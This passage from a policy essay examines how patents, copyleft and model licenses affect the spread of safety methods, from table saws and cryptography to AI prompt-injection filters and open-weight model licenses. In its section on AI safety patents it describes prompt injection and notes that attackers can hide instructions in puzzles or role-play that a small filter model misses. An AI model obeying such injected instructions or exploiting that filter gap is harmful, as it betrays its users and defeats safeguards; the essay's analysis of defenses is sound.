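A second group of proposals would attach conditions to shared code and data instead of refusing permission. They borrow from copyleft licenses, which let anyone use and change a program as long as they pass on the same terms. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). *A Viral License for AI Safety* (2021), by Ivan Vendrov and Nat Kozak, proposes a similar license whose safety terms would also apply to whatever developers built on the shared work. Esvelt had compared his own plan for gene drives to copyleft.

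Copyleft is only useful if someone enforces it, and volunteer programmers rarely have the money to sue. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed a solution modeled on patent trolls, companies that collect patents to sue people. Developers would release AI products under a copyleft license with ethical conditions and assign the right to enforce it to one trusted organization. That organization could then act somewhat like a regulator without a new law. Supporters in the AI safety community call the idea "troll for good", while skeptics there expect such lawsuits to put startups out of business but not the largest companies.

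A safety license would have to apply to anyone who uses the code, whereas the GPL's duty to share applies only when someone distributes a program. A company can modify GPL code and run it on its own servers without sharing the changes, and most leading AI models reach their users through such servers. The code's owner would have the same trouble as a patent holder in detecting violations inside a closed laboratory.

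Copyright is easier to avoid than a patent, because a company that dislikes a license's terms can write its own code. A license would have the most influence over things that are expensive to recreate, such as a large dataset or the weights of a capable model. Some developers already release weights under behavioral-use licenses, which forbid specific uses such as surveillance.

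## Patented safety methods outside AI

Szilard and the Broad Institute used ownership to stop people from doing something. Most owners of safety inventions want people to use them, and either charge for their use or give them away. A royalty should reduce adoption, as the worked example showed. But a safety method can also spread slowly because it is expensive to build in, because manufacturers fear lawsuits or because customers won't pay extra for it. In several well-known cases, these factors explain slow adoption better than the patent does.

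### Table saws

A table saw has a blade that sticks up through a flat table. SawStop, a company in Oregon, sells saws that detect a hand touching the blade by its electrical conductivity. According to staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a brake then stops the blade and moves it below the table quickly enough to avoid injury. The user usually still gets a small cut. Each stop uses up the brake cartridge and often ruins the blade.

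*CPSC’s Proposed Rule* (Miller and Yarborough, 2017) cites an estimate of 54,800 table saw blade-contact injuries in 2015. The National Consumers League gives a similar yearly number, including 4,000 amputations, and puts the cost to society at over $4 billion, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

SawStop's founders first tried to license the device to the big toolmakers. They asked for 3% of the wholesale price, rising to 8% if most of the industry joined. No manufacturer went ahead, and in 2004 SawStop began selling its own saws. On a saw that wholesales for $150, an 8% royalty is $12, much less than the cost of the brake, the electronics and a frame strong enough to withstand the sudden stop.

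Manufacturers had other reasons to refuse. Buyers of the cheapest saws compare prices, and a company that put the brake on one model would have made it easier to argue in court that its other models were defective. Liability could also be a reason to adopt the brake. In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to a flooring worker who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw without such a device, but the rest of the industry still didn't adopt one.

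The patents became an obstacle when a competitor tried to sell its own version. In 2016, Bosch launched a saw that pulled the blade out of the way without destroying it. SawStop complained to the U.S. International Trade Commission, which found infringement and barred the saw from import in 2017. According to *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*, on the trade site Pro Tool Reviews, SawStop has used lawsuits to defeat almost every rival attempt at a similar safety device.

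CPSC had meanwhile begun work on a mandatory standard in 2011. Its 2017 proposal would have limited the cut to 3.5 millimeters when a test probe touched the blade at one meter per second. At that speed, the saw has about 3.5 milliseconds to detect the contact and stop or retract the blade. Any technology that passed would have been legal, but a manufacturer would still have had to avoid infringing SawStop's patents. CPSC (2023) published a revised proposal after a special study of injuries.

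In February 2024, SawStop (2024) promised to give one patent, number 9,724,840, to the public on the day the rule took effect, saying that the rule's opponents had called this patent their main obstacle. Two of the agency's commissioners, Feldman and Dziak (2024), objected in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”* that the company owned more than 100 patents and had just sued Felder, a manufacturer whose safety device CPSC staff had identified as a potential competitor.

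Peter Feldman later became CPSC's acting chairman, and in August 2025 the agency announced that it would drop the rule. In the announcement, he objected to rules that "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". He didn't name SawStop there, but its parent company is German. CPSC (2025) withdrew the proposal that September, and any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal. SawStop had made its promise conditional on the rule, so it no longer has to give up the patent.

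SawStop's patents help explain why so few companies sell saws with this protection today, but not why the industry turned down a cheap license two decades ago. The patents probably did more damage indirectly, by giving opponents of a mandate a good argument against it. A mandate would have dealt with weak demand and with each company's fear of being the only one to raise its prices.

### Signatures, encryption and the standards agency

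Cryptography is a better test of the effects of patents, because a programmer can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost and several algorithms can often do the same job. Most developers use whatever algorithms the standards bodies choose, and the most influential of these bodies is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A digital signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it. The German mathematician Claus Schnorr published an efficient signature method in 1989 and received an American patent on it in 1991. That same year, NIST proposed a related method, the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA). A National Security Agency employee had designed it, and the government let anyone use it for free. Schnorr said that DSA infringed his patent, and the government disagreed. NIST made DSA a federal standard in 1994, and a variant of it later came into wide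 use in web security and Bitcoin.

Schnorr's method is simpler than DSA, and by 1996 cryptographers had a kind of security proof for it that DSA lacked. It came into wider use after its patent expired in 2008. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues published a popular variant in 2011, Bitcoin added Schnorr signatures in 2021, and NIST approved the 2011 variant in 2023. The timing suggests that the patent held the method back, although NIST might have preferred a government design anyway. A patent's effects can also outlast it, since NIST took 15 years after the expiry to approve a version of the method.

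The encryption method OCB has a similar history. Ordinary encryption hides a message but doesn't reveal whether someone has altered it. UC Davis' *OCB* explains that OCB provides both privacy and protection against tampering. It runs the underlying cipher about once on each block of data, while a rival, CCM, runs it about twice. The group that designed Wi-Fi security initially chose OCB, but OCB's inventor, Phillip Rogaway, and two other parties had patent claims on this kind of encryption, and the group switched to the unpatented CCM. NIST approved CCM in 2004 and another unpatented rival, GCM, in 2007.

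Rogaway later offered free licenses for open-source software and for other non-military software, but hardware makers still had to negotiate. The licenses came after the standards bodies had made their choices, and developers had to work out whether their products qualified. He eventually let the patents lapse by not paying the maintenance fees. Callas (2021) reported the lapse in a February post to a cryptography mailing list, *AES GCM insecure vs OCB1/OCB3*, after noticing it in the patent office's records. He was replying to another engineer, Paul Wouters, who had written that, based on the latest public information, he still couldn't use OCB in an internet security protocol.

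Rogaway then publicly confirmed that he had abandoned the patents, in a message that Salz (2021) forwarded to the list in *Direct public confirmation from Dr. Rogaway*. He admitted that he had been telling people this privately for some time but had not announced it. By the next day, the programmer Werner Koch had proposed making OCB compulsory and another mode, EAX, optional in OpenPGP, a standard for encrypted email. The version of OpenPGP published in 2024 made both changes.

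This is unusually direct evidence that a patent, or just doubt about one, kept people from using a good method. It also shows that giving up a patent late has a limited effect. Most encrypted web traffic still uses GCM, and Intel's processors have had special instructions to speed up GCM since 2010. OCB came into wider use where engineers were still choosing a method.

When NIST sought encryption that could withstand quantum computers, it told competitors that free availability had helped the adoption of its earlier standards, and that it strongly preferred methods whose owners would license them without charge (NIST, 2017). It later chose Kyber, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key, even though outsiders claimed that Kyber used their patented ideas.

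cr.yp.to's *patent timeline*, which Bernstein compiled, follows what happened next. Bernstein had backed a rival method, but the timeline quotes NIST's own documents. An internal draft of March 2, 2022 said that NIST was standardizing Kyber. In April, NIST blamed the delay in announcing its choice on legal and procedural steps. On July 5 it signed a license with the University of Limoges and CNRS, the French national research center, and announced its choice of Kyber the same day. The patents may therefore have cost about four months, in a project that took eight years to produce a standard.

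NIST's summary of the agreements covers two sets of patents, one American and one French. The owners agreed not to charge people who use Kyber as NIST publishes it or enforce the patents against them. The license may not cover modified versions, which discourages improvements as well as careless changes. NIST has released only excerpts of the agreements, so outsiders don't know whether it paid the owners, according to EIP's *The contentious role of intellectual property in cryptographic standardisation*.

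Two of Kyber's designers, Lyubashevsky and Stehlé, thought NIST should have ignored the French patent. They argued that CNRS had contradicted its own claim during a separate dispute over the patent's validity. They may have been right, but a company deciding whether to install Kyber on millions of devices worries about being sued as well as about losing. NIST's licenses removed that worry without the argument having to be settled. Google Chrome began using Kyber in August 2023, a year before the final standard.

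### Seat belts

Critics of SawStop often cite Volvo as the better example. The Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the three-point seat belt. Volvo applied for a Swedish patent in August 1958 and began fitting the belt to its cars in 1959. According to Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives*, the company gave the patent "for free to the world".

The evidence for this gift is weaker than its fame suggests. Volvo's page is the company's own account, written decades later. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* also says Volvo decided to make the design free, and seems to place the decision around 1963. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes a 2019 magazine article, according to which Volvo took out an "open patent" and didn't enforce it, but patent law has no such category. The German and Swedish patent offices have both published short histories of the belt, and neither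 mentions free licensing.

Volvo may well have let everyone use the belt, and no famous lawsuit suggests otherwise. But unless a company grants a written license or makes a public promise, its competitors have no assurance that it won't sue. The patent may also have been easy to avoid. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new, because another kind of three-point belt already existed.

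The patent was not the main obstacle to seat belt use, whatever Volvo did with it. By 1961, over three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had seat belts of some kind, according to the German patent office's history, *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. Germany didn't require belts in new cars until 1974, or require people to wear them until 1976. Even then, only about 60% did. In August 1984 the government introduced a fine of 40 marks for not wearing one, and the rate rose above 90%. Free access to the design could not have produced that increase, because these drivers already had belts in their cars.

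### The smog agreement

American carmakers signed a royalty-free license for pollution controls, and the government later accused them of using it to delay adoption. In July 1955, 11 vehicle manufacturers and three suppliers agreed to share their patents and research on reducing emissions, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*. They also agreed not to publish results or offer a device to the public unless all consented. In January 1958, a committee of their engineering executives endorsed "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any smog device. Chrysler and General Motors felt Ford had been winning publicity for its work on catalysts.

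One of the devices at issue, positive crankcase ventilation, simply sends unburned fuel that leaks past an engine's pistons back to be burned. The idea was decades old, and the U.S. Army had fitted it to amphibious trucks by 1942, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Science, Skullduggery, and Bad Faith*. The device cost car buyers $5 to $10 and carried no royalty. The Justice Department sued in 1969, alleging that the companies had agreed to wait until the 1963 models to install it nationwide, though they could have done so a year earlier (Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*). It also alleged that they had used the agreement to hold down the prices they paid outsiders for pollution patents.

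No court ruled on whether the delay happened. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved a settlement in October 1969 without an admission of guilt. A Justice Department memo that reached Congress in 1971 showed that officials had recommended criminal charges. States and cities also sued to make the companies fit controls to older cars. The judge in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installation, but he dismissed the claims because he found antitrust law to be the wrong remedy for smog. He also held that sharing the patents was not illegal in itself.

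If the allegation is true, the common adoption date delayed adoption by removing the reward for fitting a safety device early. Normally, a carmaker that does so can advertise the device, and its competitors then have to catch up. Free sharing may have made the agreement easier to keep, since no company had an exclusive device worth launching early. Adoption could be slow even without royalties because every company knew that its rivals would wait too.

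The 1969 settlement barred the automakers from agreeing to delay emission controls. According to a summary of a later order in the case, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1981), it also barred them from sharing confidential information about those controls. *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed the second restriction and allowed joint research, but the companies still could not agree to delay a device or restrict one another's decisions about when to install it. They also had to license the shared patents free of charge to anyone who asked and give technical reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. AI laboratories worried about antitrust law could use the distinction between joint research and joint delay, since sharing a safety method is much easier to defend than agreeing on when to deploy it.

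### The Eco-Patent Commons

Several multinational companies set up the Eco-Patent Commons in January 2008. They eventually listed 248 patents covering 94 environmental inventions for anyone to use without paying. Hall and Helmers, in *Innovation and diffusion of clean/green technology*, compared 238 of the patents with others in the same technologies or from the same companies. Their early study suggested that the commons could help useful technologies spread.

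The commons shut down in 2016. Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2018), in *Green Technology Diffusion*, returned to the question with more years of data and a survey of participants. They found that the commons had not increased the spread of the pledged inventions and identified problems with its structure. Some use may have gone unnoticed, because patent data do not capture a factory that uses a pledged method without patenting anything.

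The result is unsurprising. Companies have little reason to give away patents that earn money, so many pledged inventions were probably ones few people had wanted to license. The commons also offered only legal permission, not the know-how, equipment or help a small company might need to install a new industrial process. American chemists had the same difficulty with the confiscated German patents.

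### Pledge, pool, license or mandate

A pledge is the simplest remedy because the owner can act alone, but its value depends on the terms. ISARA's *NIST Grant*, a promise by a Canadian security company not to enforce patents needed for a NIST standard, doesn't protect anyone who sues ISARA over patents or who fails to make the same promise. Such terms protect the owner from patent suits, but they also mean that a careful user has to consult a lawyer. Rogaway's lapsed patents show that a pledge also has to be public. A pledge also doesn't reduce the cost of using the invention, which deterred the toolmakers.

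A patent pool can lower the combined royalty when a product needs patents from many owners, but it also brings competitors together, and they may discuss other matters, as the carmakers' agreement shows. A negotiated license, like the ones for Kyber, requires a buyer with bargaining power. NIST had some because it could choose another algorithm, as it had done rather than adopt Schnorr signatures. When NIST announced Kyber, some of the patent agreements were still unfinished. It expected to complete them, but warned in its selection report that it might switch to a rival method, NTRU, if they weren't in place by the end of 2022.

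A mandate is the only one of the four that reaches people who wouldn't use the method even if it were free. But it also makes the patent more valuable, so the owner can charge more. In the earlier example, the method cost each developer 20 to use, the owner charged 40, and 40 of the 100 developers adopted it. Suppose the law now requires the method, and each developer earns 100 from a product it would have to withdraw if it refused. Each developer will then pay up to 100 more than before. At a price *p* above 80, the owner sells to 180 − *p* developers, and earns the most by charging 90.

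| | Royalty | Developers using the method | Developers leaving the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent, no mandate | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Free license, no mandate | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Mandate, patent enforced | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Mandate with a free license | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Mandating a safety method while its patent is in force more than doubles the royalty and drives some developers out, which is roughly what toolmakers feared from SawStop. Combining the mandate with a free license avoids both problems. SawStop offered something similar, but for only one patent, and it would have kept control of its other patents after the rule made them more valuable.

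Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, if a company needs a patented technology to meet certain emission limits and has no reasonable alternative, a court can order the owner to license it on reasonable terms. Regulators who want to require a patented AI safety method could ask for a similar law, or do as NIST did and keep an alternative available until the owner has signed a license.

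## Patents on AI safety methods and how those methods spread

OpenAI and Anthropic own few patents on the methods that make their models safer. Security companies that sell filters for AI models own more and have a stronger reason to enforce them. Most safety methods still reach other developers through papers, free code and downloadable models, so patents probably slow their spread less today than cost, lost performance and missing know-how do.

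### What the leading developers own

Some patent analysts measure portfolios by counting patent families, which are groups of filings on the same invention, and others count individual patents.

| Developer | Source | Total | Filed by the developer itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PatentVest | 69 families | 49 |
| Anthropic | PatentVest | about 17 families | about 1 |
| Anthropic | Lumenci | 61 patents | 1 |
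| Anthropic | GreyB | 39 patents, 30 of them granted | not given |

The OpenAI figures come from PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), a trade report. OpenAI acquired 16 of its patent families with Rain Neuromorphics, a chip startup, and four with Rockset, a database company. OpenAI often files the same invention several ways, so PatentVest counts about 35 distinct inventions. GreyB's *Anthropic Patents* and the patent consultancy Lumenci give different figures for Anthropic, perhaps because they counted at different times. But Lumenci and PatentVest agree that Anthropic filed only about one of its patents itself. PatentVest says that one covers an agent that operates software on a screen, and traces the oldest of the others to IBM.

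PatentVest's main conclusion is that OpenAI patents products, not model architecture, pretraining or alignment methods. That seems right for alignment training, since the list contains no patent on training a model to behave well. It is wrong for safety methods more broadly, because the list includes a classifier that flags sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm material, a tool that removes personal information from text, and an automated check on whether custom assistants break OpenAI's policies. One filing, on an agent that controls a computer, describes a safety layer that reads the model's description of its next action and blocks dangerous actions.

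PatentVest also says the leading laboratories as a group leave their science unpatented. DeepMind's application in *Ex parte Desjardins*, which covers a training method, is a clear exception. Because applications stay secret for about 18 months, a report from July 2026 can't include anything OpenAI filed after early 2025. PatentVest mainly read each patent's description rather than its claims.

Training from human feedback is probably the most widely used safety method. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. OpenAI published its work on the method without patenting it, according to PatentVest, so nobody can now patent what those papers disclosed, though anyone can still patent an improvement. Patsnap, a patent data company, lists Google and AI Redefined among the companies that have filed patents on systems for learning from human feedback.

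### What the patents cover

Many safety patents concern prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its user. According to *Securing AI Through Patented Innovation* (Pearcy, 2025), HiddenLayer, a security company in Texas, had 25 granted patents by October 2025. HiddenLayer says that 14 of them protect language models.

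One of these, HiddenLayer's *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier*, was granted in March 2025. Its first claim covers a method in which a system:

1. receives a prompt on its way to a generative AI model, while running in a separate environment, remote from the one that runs the model;
2. checks the prompt with several classifiers, of which one is trained to spot one type of injection and another a different type;
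3. lets the prompt through if it looks harmless;
4. otherwise keeps it from the model, with a response that depends on which type of attack the classifiers found.

A developer infringes this claim only by doing everything it describes. One that ran the filter alongside the model, used a single classifier, or blocked every attack in the same way would probably not infringe. This patent therefore doesn't cover the basic idea of screening prompts before a model reads them. HiddenLayer's other patents may cover some of what this one leaves out.

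Another patent, *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis*, describes monitoring a model from the inside. According to its abstract, the system passes a prompt through the layers of the model, or of a stand-in for it, and applies a classifier to an intermediate result to decide whether the prompt is malicious. Many safety researchers do something similar when they train simple detectors on a model's internal activity. Whether their work would infringe depends on the patent's claims, and claims are usually narrower than the abstract.

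The security company Preamble received a patent in 2024 and announced that it had exclusive rights to the mitigation of prompt injection in models that accept text. Preamble owns only what the patent's claims cover, so the announcement is better read as marketing. Taken literally, it would cover nearly every prompt filter on the market. Preamble offers its patented technology to customers to use in their own AI products.

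Other applicants have had less success. In one case from patent office records collected by IPAuthor, an examiner rejected claims on a prompt injection defense as an abstract idea and kept the rejection after the applicant amended the claims.

HiddenLayer and Preamble would also have trouble proving that an AI company infringes, because outsiders can't tell how many classifiers screen a hosted model's prompts. They could more easily inspect a filter that a competitor sells to customers, so these patents are probably a bigger threat to rival security vendors than to OpenAI or Google.

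### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) is a few sentences long. OpenAI promises to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party doesn't threaten or assert a claim against it, start a proceeding against it, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

The conditions about claims and proceedings don't mention patents, so on a literal reading, a newspaper that sued OpenAI over copyright would lose the pledge's protection, and a scientist who testified for the newspaper might lose it too. The condition about harm is even broader, because OpenAI doesn't define harm or name anyone to decide what counts. A competitor that takes OpenAI's customers harms it in one sense, and a researcher who publishes a way around its safety filters could be accused of harming its users.

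OpenAI would be unlikely to sue such a researcher for patent infringement. But a pledge is meant to let people use a method without guessing what the owner will do. OpenAI's pledge doesn't list the patents, specify how long the promise lasts, or state whether it would bind a company that bought them. Courts can sometimes hold an owner to a public promise that others have relied on, but the conditions in this one are so loose that OpenAI's lawyers would have many ways to argue that a researcher hadn't met them.

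### The Shared AI License Foundation

In April 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech launched a patent commons for AI. The launch announcement from the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL, 2026) also names Block and Figma as members and eBay and TD Bank as board observers. Each member licenses its relevant patents to all the others. According to *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, the license is worldwide and royalty-free, but a member can't transfer or sublicense it. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies.

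The license covers foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, and their supporting software, including training software. It excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of a model built for a particular field, as Scherer (2026) reports in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*. A training method that makes a model safer would presumably be covered. A prompt filter is harder to classify because it could count as supporting software or as part of an application.

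The commons is smaller than its members' total patent holdings suggest. Scherer writes that members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI, but the Shared AI License Foundation says only that they have filed or acquired that many patent families since 2019. Most of these have nothing to do with foundation models. By Scherer's figures, about 4% of IBM's portfolio, 3% of Microsoft's and 41% of Anthropic's would qualify, and Anthropic's share would make up 0.3% of the commons. If Anthropic has 17 families, then 7 qualify, which implies a total of roughly 2,300. Using Lumenci's count of 61 patents instead gives about 8,400. IBM would supply 60% of the total and Microsoft 32%.

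The foundation's main limitation in spreading safety methods is who gets the license. Scherer (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* that OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI were not members at the launch, and that the foundation was still looking for members in late May. Universities and small open-source projects are unlikely to pay the fee. Members also can't sublicense, so a member that releases a model's weights apparently can't pass on the other members' patent rights to the people who download them.

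SAIL also gives members the same access to methods for making models more capable as to methods for making them safer. Its stated purpose is to speed up the development of foundation models. If the license does speed up research, it will probably speed up mostly capabilities research, because most research is on capabilities.

### Lawsuits and a bill

The University of Tennessee Research Foundation sued Anthropic in 2026, alleging that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, infringes two patents on neuromorphic networks, which are computing systems modeled on the brain. The foundation wants damages and a permanent injunction, and Anthropic denies the allegations. *From Neuromorphic Hardware to Claude Code*, an analysis written by ChatGPT and published by p4sc4l, is the fullest account, so the details below are less certain than if they came from the complaint.

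The patents date from 2013 and 2014, before Claude Code existed. One claim requires a network of configurable neurons and synapses that predicts when a component will fail and sends a control signal in response. The research foundation argues that Claude Code does this when it checks a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) before running it. The suit is over a coding product, but one of the features it targets is therefore a safety check. The theory looks strained because it has to treat the agent's scheduler, screen layout and command checks as a single network of neurons. A court could reject it if any one required element is missing.

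The evidence in the case matters more for safety. To argue that Claude's weights are the patent's interconnected circuit elements, the research foundation quotes Anthropic's published interpretability work, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Anthropic staff had described features of the model as neurons and groups of features as circuits. Those terms are ordinary in the field and may not persuade a judge. But a company's lawyers could reasonably respond by reviewing safety papers more heavily before publication, or by asking researchers to write less about how a product works. That would slow the spread of safety research even if nobody asserted a patent on a safety method.

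The other notable suit of 2026 has less to do with safety. Many Worlds, a company whose patents claim dates as early as 2011, sued OpenAI in Texas on August 31 over personalized search, recommendations and text generation, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (2026). Neither company was a founding member of SAIL. A patent commons can't protect its members from a patent owner that has no AI products, because that owner doesn't need anyone else's license and so has no reason to join.

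Congress may also weaken the position of some foreign patent owners. The Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act, introduced in the House in June 2026, relies on three security watchlists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (IANS's *Chinese patents face US crackdown bill* (2026)). It would make little difference to safety methods. Chinese laboratories that publish their methods would continue to do so, and American developers would have one fewer group of patent owners to worry about.

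### How safety methods reach other developers

AI safety methods spread mainly through published papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. About 39% were on better ways of training from human feedback, 24% were on interpretability, and none were on how to limit the damage from a model that is working against its developer. The count leaves out unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons companies might not publish, but patents aren't among them. They say the work can also make a competitor's models more capable, it could help foreign governments or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard, and writing papers takes time.

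Once a method is public, other people write it up in more usable form. For example, the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains every stage of that method, from collecting data to the final training, for readers who know some mathematics. A developer who wants to use the method today doesn't need a license or a contact at OpenAI.

Testing tools spread in a similar way. Nvidia maintains garak, an open-source program that sends a language model a library of adversarial prompts and automatically checks the answers for known kinds of failure, according to the technical site 0x4d31. HiddenLayer sells a product that does much the same. A free tool like garak limits what any patent owner can charge, as long as the tool doesn't infringe the patent.

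A downloadable classifier is the most complete form of sharing because it gives users a working filter and not only a description of one. Two well-known examples have different license terms. Meta releases Llama Guard, which labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, under the same community license as its Llama models. The license forbids certain uses, such as weapons development, and requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for permission. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text against a policy the developer writes, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no list of forbidden uses.

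The license on the first version of Llama Guard barred people from using its output to improve other language models, so a developer couldn't use its labels to train a competing model to refuse harmful requests. Later versions allow this, but any model trained that way and released to others must have a name starting with "Llama". Apache 2.0, the license on gpt-oss-safeguard, has no such rule. It also grants a license to any of the contributor's patents the software necessarily uses, and withdraws that license only from someone who sues claiming the software infringes a patent. People who use gpt-oss-safeguard therefore don't have to rely on OpenAI's much vaguer patent pledge.

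### Patents compared with other barriers

Patents and cost are hardly obstacles to the spread of text watermarking. A language model writes by choosing each word from several likely ones. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text adjusts the choice between equally likely words in a pattern that works as a key, and a detector with the key can later recognize the text. Google made it open source in October 2024 (Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024)). It adds almost no computation to running the model, according to Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?*, though a user can remove the watermark by paraphrasing. The remaining obstacle is that a developer gains little from watermarking its own model. Watermarking benefits teachers, editors and others who want to identify AI text, while some of the developer's customers don't want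 their text to be identifiable.

Training from human feedback is the opposite case. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes a model more likely to give users helpful answers. This gave developers a commercial reason to adopt it, and they did. The two cases suggest that adoption depends more on what a method does for the developer's product than on what it costs to obtain.

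The biggest barrier to using filters is performance. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that a filter has to judge each prompt quickly, so developers use a model that is faster and less capable than the one it protects. An attacker can then hide an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that the small model can't decode but the large one can. A filter as capable as the main model would fix this but would cost much more per request. Adding filters also makes a system more complicated to build, and a free patent license wouldn't help with any of these problems.

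Lack of know-how is a separate obstacle to the spread of safety methods. OpenAI's paper on its moderation system, *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024), seems to describe the same method as the company's patent application on content classification. According to the paper, success depends on a chain of careful steps, including defining the categories, writing instructions for the people who label examples, checking the quality of the labels and searching for rare cases. A reader learns the steps but doesn't get the labeled examples or the judgment that went into them. A downloadable classifier avoids this problem because its developer has already done the work.

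PatentVest counted patents, and Delaney and colleagues counted papers. Neither measured whether a patent has stopped a developer from using a safety method, so the view that patents matter little in AI is inferred from the other barriers. That inference could be wrong, because a small company that avoids a filter after a lawyer's warning leaves no public record. Researchers could test it by applying Murray and Stern's before-and-after comparison to how often open-source projects use a published safety method. The closest evidence is from cryptography, where doubts about patents kept engineers from using OCB for years.

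Those engineers were choosing methods for a standard, and AI standards may soon involve similar choices. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, and CMS notes that their intellectual property rules could lead to standards-essential patents, which cover methods that a standard requires. A standard that required a separate detector for each type of prompt injection, and a different response to each, would come close to HiddenLayer's claim, and developers following it could no longer avoid the claim by using a simpler filter.

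## Licenses on downloadable AI models

A developer that releases a model's weights can't close a user's account or take the file back, so whatever control it keeps comes from the license. Many developers use licenses to forbid surveillance, weapons work and other harmful uses. There is little evidence that these bans prevent misuse, though some policymakers count on them to do so. The bans have a weak legal basis, are often missing from models built on the original, and mainly influence companies and researchers who weren't planning any harm.

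### Types of license

Permissive licenses let people do almost anything with a model. The MIT License, originally a software license, allows use "without restriction" as long as every copy keeps the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is similar but also grants patent rights.

Some companies write their own terms, often called community licenses. Meta's Llama licenses, which also cover the Llama Guard classifier, are the best known. They come with an acceptable use policy that bans violence, terrorism and unlicensed medical practice, among other things. The policy for Llama 3.2 also forbids users to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures".

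Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are behavioral-use licenses that developers can reuse for different models. An OpenRAIL license allows commercial use but lists forbidden uses, and anyone who redistributes the model must include the list. The 2022 license for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, forbade using it to "provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Llama's license also counts as a behavioral-use license because of its acceptable use policy.

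| License | Limits on business use | Forbidden harmful uses | Duties when passing the model on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT | None | None | Keep the copyright notice |
| Llama 3.1 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need permission | A long list in a separate policy | Include the license; start a new model's name with "Llama" |
| OpenRAIL | None | A list in the license | Impose the same list |
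| Kimi K3 (2026) | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement | None beyond obeying the law | Keep the license notice |

Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted behavioral-use clauses by the end of 2023. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues counted the licenses on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in April 2025. Of the 605,367 models with a license label, 63% had a permissive license and 19% had one written specifically for AI, such as Llama's or OpenRAIL. Most of the site's 1.6 million models had no usable label, so the AI-specific licenses covered about 7% of the total. That figure is only a rough measure of how many models have use restrictions, because uploaders choose their own labels.

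### Why the bans may be unenforceable

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), computer scientist Peter Henderson and law professor Mark Lemley argue that most of these terms would be hard to enforce in court. Their argument starts with copyright. Copying someone's work without permission is illegal, so an owner can grant permission on conditions, and a user who breaks them becomes an infringer. This applies even to people who never dealt with the owner. But if nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people can copy them without permission, and breaking the conditions is not infringement.

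Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because weights have no human author and because copyright doesn't cover purely functional things. They also consider two ways around this. A developer could claim that its model is a compilation of its training data, but it rarely owns that data, and arguing that a model contains copies of texts would help the authors who are suing AI companies. A developer could instead rely on copyright in the software it releases for running the model, which it probably does own, but users can easily switch to other software.

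The case for controlling a model's outputs is even weaker. Machine-made text generally has no copyright, and most AI companies assign any rights they have in it to the user. The Llama 2 license, like that of the first Llama Guard, nevertheless prohibited using outputs to improve other language models. Someone who finds those outputs on a public website has not agreed to that rule.

A license can be enforceable as a contract even if copyright doesn't protect the model, but many people who use an open-weight model never accept a contract. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the terms. But people regularly re-upload models elsewhere with the license changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to any terms.

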